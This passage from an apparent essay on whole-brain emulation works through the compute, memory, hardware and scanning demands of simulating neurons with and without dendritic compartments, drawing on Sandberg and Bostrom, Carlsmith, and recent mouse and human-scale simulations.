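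Simulating synapses takes little compute compared with simulating fully detailed neurons. Even the highest synapse estimate in the table adds only $10^{17}$ operations per second, a ten-thousandth of what 10,000 compartments in every neuron would need.

### Earlier estimates for the whole brain

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated totals of $10^{18}$ operations per second for a network of spiking point neurons and $10^{22}$ for compartment models. The gap is ten thousandfold rather than a millionfold because their point-neuron figure already includes synapses updated every millisecond.

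The factors in Sandberg and Bostrom's table do not multiply to these totals. For point neurons, $10^{15}$ connections, 10 operations and 1,000 steps per second make $10^{19}$ operations per second. For compartment models, $10^{15}$ compartments at 1,000 operations per millisecond make $10^{21}$, which matches the worked calculation. The table's total is ten times higher because it counts 1,000 operations for each of 10,000 steps per second. With both totals corrected, compartment models need only 100 times as much computation as point neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom call their estimates quite debatable and claim only the right order of magnitude, but the corrections reduce this ratio by two orders of magnitude.

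They also estimated when a million dollars would buy enough computing power. Their estimate for point neurons was 2019 if prices followed the supercomputer trend and 2042 if prices followed the trend for ordinary computers. For compartment models, the estimates were 2033 and 2068.

Carlsmith instead estimated how much computation is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. He finds it plausible that $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second would be enough, and puts the chance that more than $10^{21}$ are needed at less than 10 percent. These figures don't directly measure what experience requires, since a machine could perform every human task without containing anything like coupling.

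Carlsmith's treatment of dendrites is still useful because it shows how much the required computation depends on the simulation method. If adding each input takes one operation and the nonlinear step that turns the sum into an output takes ten, a point neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,010 operations. If the inputs are instead divided among ten dendritic units, each with its own nonlinear step, and the soma adds their outputs and applies a final nonlinear step, the total is 1,120, or 11 percent more. A dendrite is a tree, so it cannot have more nonlinear units than inputs, which limits the increase to about elevenfold. Carlsmith credits this argument to Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to the project.

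The limit holds if the computer adds all 1,000 inputs at every step. But if each input fires once a second, only about one spike arrives per millisecond, and an efficient program would process only that spike. The point neuron would then need 11 operations per millisecond and the neuron with ten dendritic units about 121. The dendrites would therefore multiply the computation by 11 instead of adding 11 percent, and several hundred units would multiply it by several hundred. Carlsmith suggests that programs might avoid this by not recalculating every unit at every step.

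The highest figure in Carlsmith's discussion of dendrites comes from the deep artificial network that Beniaguev, Segev and London trained to copy a simulated layer 5 cell. The network needs about $2\times10^{10}$ operations per second for one cell, or $2\times10^{21}$ for a brain. Carlsmith treated this as weak evidence because a smaller network might do the same job. His caution was justified, because Spieler and colleagues later fitted a unit with about 8,000 adjustable parameters to the same cell. If the unit uses each parameter once per millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition, it needs about $1.6\times10^{7}$ operations per second, less than a thousandth of the earlier network's figure. Copying every neuron's spikes this way would take roughly $1.4\times10^{18}$ operations per second.

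AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates from $10^{12}$ to $10^{28}$ operations per second for replicating the brain's relevant activities. The estimates differ mostly because researchers disagree about how much detail is relevant, so counting neurons or synapses more precisely would do little to narrow the range.

### Simulations of mouse, monkey and human scale

In 2025 Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues simulated the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model had more than 9 million neurons, each with hundreds of compartments, and 26 billion synapses. GeekWire reports that simulating one second of activity took at most 32 seconds. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the model, said that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller.

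This run allows a check on the worked calculation. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of $7.3\times10^{15}$ operations per second for it. If that speed and the 32 seconds describe the same conditions, one second of brain time took

$$7.3\times10^{15} \times 32 \approx 2.3\times10^{17}$$

operations, or about $2.6\times10^{10}$ per neuron. That is far more than Izhikevich's figures would suggest, since 300 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments should need only $3.6\times10^{8}$. The simulated cells have synapses and probably more kinds of ion channel than the Hodgkin-Huxley model, and large programs also do arithmetic that a count of equations leaves out.

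At the measured rate per neuron, simulating 86 billion neurons would take $2.2\times10^{21}$ operations per second. The worked calculation's figure for full detail, about $10^{21}$, is therefore not an exaggeration, and a few hundred compartments per cell may be enough to reach it. Giving only the 2.6 billion layer 5 pyramidal cells this much detail would take about $7\times10^{19}$. Human neurons are larger than mouse neurons and would probably take more computation.

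The mouse model also shows that a simulation with many compartments can still lack part of the mechanism the theories require. Arkhipov said the model omits plasticity and the effects of neuromodulators, including acetylcholine, which helps open the gate in DIT. A network of two-compartment neurons with a gate has less dendritic detail but includes a simple version of what controls coupling.

Point-neuron simulations can be much larger for the same amount of computing. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran a model of 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex on 32 graphics processors. The model had 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, and it ran about 15 times slower than real time. The mouse model had nearly the same number of synapses but used 145,728 computing nodes and ran about half as fast as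 the macaque model. The programs and machines differ too much for an exact comparison, but the difference in hardware gives an idea of how much more computing power it takes to simulate hundreds of compartments per neuron.

Golosio and colleagues also ran a simpler network on up to 1,024 graphics processors. The largest run had about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses. They project that their method could simulate 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER, a European supercomputer.

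In 2026, Feng and colleagues simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain. Their program, CerebroSim, ran 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. An earlier model they cite, the Digital Brain of 2024, had the same number of neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, and ran on 14,012 graphics processors. CerebroSim's main calculation took a little under 50 minutes of computing time, but Feng and colleagues do not say how much simulated time it covered, so its speed relative to a brain is unknown.

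None of these networks emulates a particular brain. CerebroSim takes neuron density and the strength of connections between regions from magnetic resonance imaging, which cannot show single cells. It then draws individual synapses at random and keeps them fixed. Still, the run shows that a present-day computer can simulate a point-neuron network the size of a human brain.

The same machine could not run a fully detailed human brain at a useful speed. If each neuron needed as much computation as in the mouse model, one second of brain time would take about 1,000 seconds at the theoretical peak of the 18,432 nodes that CerebroSim used, which is about $2.2\times10^{18}$ operations per second. Real programs run far below the peak. The mouse simulation reached about 1.7 percent of Fugaku's rated speed, and at that efficiency one second of brain time would take about 17 hours.

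### Memory and communication

Zanichelli and colleagues write that memory capacity and the speed of data exchange between processors now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing power does. CerebroSim, for example, sustained $2.4\times10^{16}$ operations per second, about 1 percent of its processors' theoretical maximum. Delivering spikes takes little arithmetic, but the program has to look up synapses scattered across memory. The messages between processors are also short, averaging 357 bytes. Feng and colleagues calculate that sending them individually would use about 4 percent of a network link's capacity, so they wrote software that bundles them.

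A second compartment requires less additional hardware than the operation count suggests. The current between soma and apical dendrite stays inside one cell, so if the emulation keeps each cell on one processor, the extra compartment sends no messages to other processors and mainly uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle. The same is true of a small circuit of point neurons that replaces a cell, as long as its units are on the same processor.

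If one response in twenty is a burst of three spikes, bursts add about 10 percent to traffic, but an emulator could send each burst as one message.

Apical compartments would also add little to the memory an emulation needs, but modelling all dendrites in detail would add far more. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 8 bytes for each connection, so 100 trillion synapses would need about 800 terabytes. Adding 13 billion apical compartments, with ten 4-byte numbers for each, would take about half a terabyte more. With 10,000 compartments in every neuron and ten variables in each, the emulation's state would take about 8,600 terabytes, even at one byte per variable.

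The nodes that CerebroSim used have about 10,600 terabytes of memory in total, so a detailed emulation, at 8,600 terabytes, might just fit, but it would run much slower than real time. Ion channels can open in a tenth of a millisecond, so the computer would have to read all of this data 10,000 times for each second of brain time. Even if the data were all in the machine's fastest memory, which can hold only about a seventh of it, those reads would take almost 600 seconds.

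CerebroSim also saves memory in a way that an emulation could not. Its synapses are random and fixed, so the program can regenerate them from a formula whenever a spike arrives instead of storing them. In a test on a small part of the network, this method and a more compact index cut memory use to 22 percent of the original. Izhikevich used the same approach in 2005 to simulate $10^{11}$ neurons on only 27 processors, though one second of activity took 50 days to compute. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that this approach makes a model ill suited to emulation. A real person's synapses follow no known formula and change as the person learns.

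The Allen Institute, a Seattle research institute, wrote in May 2026 that emulating a human brain would take something like an entire data center and was probably a few decades away. The computing power required depends on how detailed the emulation is, but the timeline depends at least as much on data.

### Analog chips

Some hardware represents dendrites physically. BrainScaleS-2, an analog chip from Heidelberg University, has 512 neuron circuits, and users can join several to make one neuron with several compartments. The circuits can produce long dendritic spikes, and their voltages change continuously, about 1,000 times faster than in a brain. This continuity is an advantage over any digital model for anyone who thinks experience requires physically continuous dynamics.

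On such a chip, each compartment uses one circuit. A brain of 86 billion point neurons would need 168 million chips to provide enough circuits, and adding a second compartment to 13 billion of the neurons would raise this to 193 million. But each circuit has only 256 synapses, so 100 trillion synapses would take about 760 million chips with or without the extra compartments. The number of synapses therefore determines the size of the system, as it does on digital machines.

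### What a scan would have to find

Emulating a particular person requires a map of that person's synapses. The most established method is to preserve the brain after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

Even a point-neuron emulation requires matching each synapse to its neuron. To do this, the software must trace the branch that carries the synapse back to a soma, which also gives the synapse's location on the dendritic tree. A point-neuron model discards that location, but obtaining it requires no extra scanning.

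Marking each synapse as apical or basal takes one bit, or 12.5 terabytes for 100 trillion synapses. Recording which of 10,000 compartments each synapse is on takes 14 bits, or 175 terabytes. Both are small compared with the 800 terabytes needed to store the connections themselves.

The scan is by far the larger expense, but both kinds of emulation need it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing a neuron costs about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, down from $16,500 for the first complete map of a worm's nervous system. At $100 each, reconstructing 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are much larger than those of a young fish. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that images of a whole human brain would take up a billion terabytes, 100,000 times the memory they expected a compartment-level emulation to need.

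Tracing errors could matter more for coupling than for most other functions, because all the synapses on an apical tuft connect to the soma through one trunk. If the software fails to follow the trunk from one slice to the next, the emulated cell loses all of that input. In a two-compartment model, it would behave as though it were permanently decoupled.

A dendrite's electrical properties are harder to measure than its shape. An electron microscope shows how thick a dendrite is, but not how easily current leaks through the membrane. The length constant $\lambda$ grows with the square root of the membrane resistance. Suppose the emulator calculates that 15 percent of a tuft signal reaches the soma, as in rats. If the true membrane resistance were twice the assumed value, the fraction for a passive, uniform cable would be $0.15^{1/\sqrt{2}}$, or 26 percent. Two dendrites that look identical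 in the images could differ considerably in how well they pass signals to the soma.

Ion channels add further uncertainty. Coupling depends on calcium and HCN channels in the apical dendrite and on metabotropic glutamate and muscarinic acetylcholine receptors, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that electron microscopy gives very little information about receptor types or the distribution of ion channels. They describe an alternative, expansion microscopy, which swells preserved tissue until a light microscope can distinguish single synapses and keeps molecular labels that show which proteins are present.

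A label would show where a receptor is, but not how strongly it affects coupling in that cell. Researchers would have to measure that effect in living cells of the same type, such as cells in tissue that surgeons remove from patients. They could then use proteins to identify each cell's type in the scanned brain and give every cell of that type the same average values. A two-compartment neuron might need about ten numbers for each cell type. Measuring ten kinds of channel in every compartment of a fully detailed neuron would take 100,000 numbers for each cell.

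The scan would need to record the amount and position of the receptors, because those determine how the gates will behave. It would not need to record whether the gates were open when the person died if gates follow the thalamus within seconds, as in the ring network. The emulation could then start with any plausible setting, and its simulated thalamus would soon control the gates.

Averages for each cell type might miss differences between people, or between cells in one person. Zanichelli and colleagues write that inferring a neuron's function from its structure remains unsolved. Passive recordings often cannot determine the missing values either, because different values can produce the same activity. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend experiments that disturb neurons and measure the response. Suzuki and Larkum's experiment is the most direct one for coupling, but nobody has a way to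 stimulate the tufts of billions of cells in a living person before a scan.

Large errors in these values could defeat the purpose of adding dendrites. If engineers set the conductance between compartments to a third of its true value in every pyramidal cell, about the same reduction Pastorelli and colleagues used to imitate deep sleep, they might build a brain with billions of apical compartments but very little coupling. They could detect an error this large by stimulating the simulated tufts and counting output spikes, which is far easier in a computer than in a brain. To correct it, they would need to know how strongly the same cells are coupled in an awake person, which nobody has measured yet.
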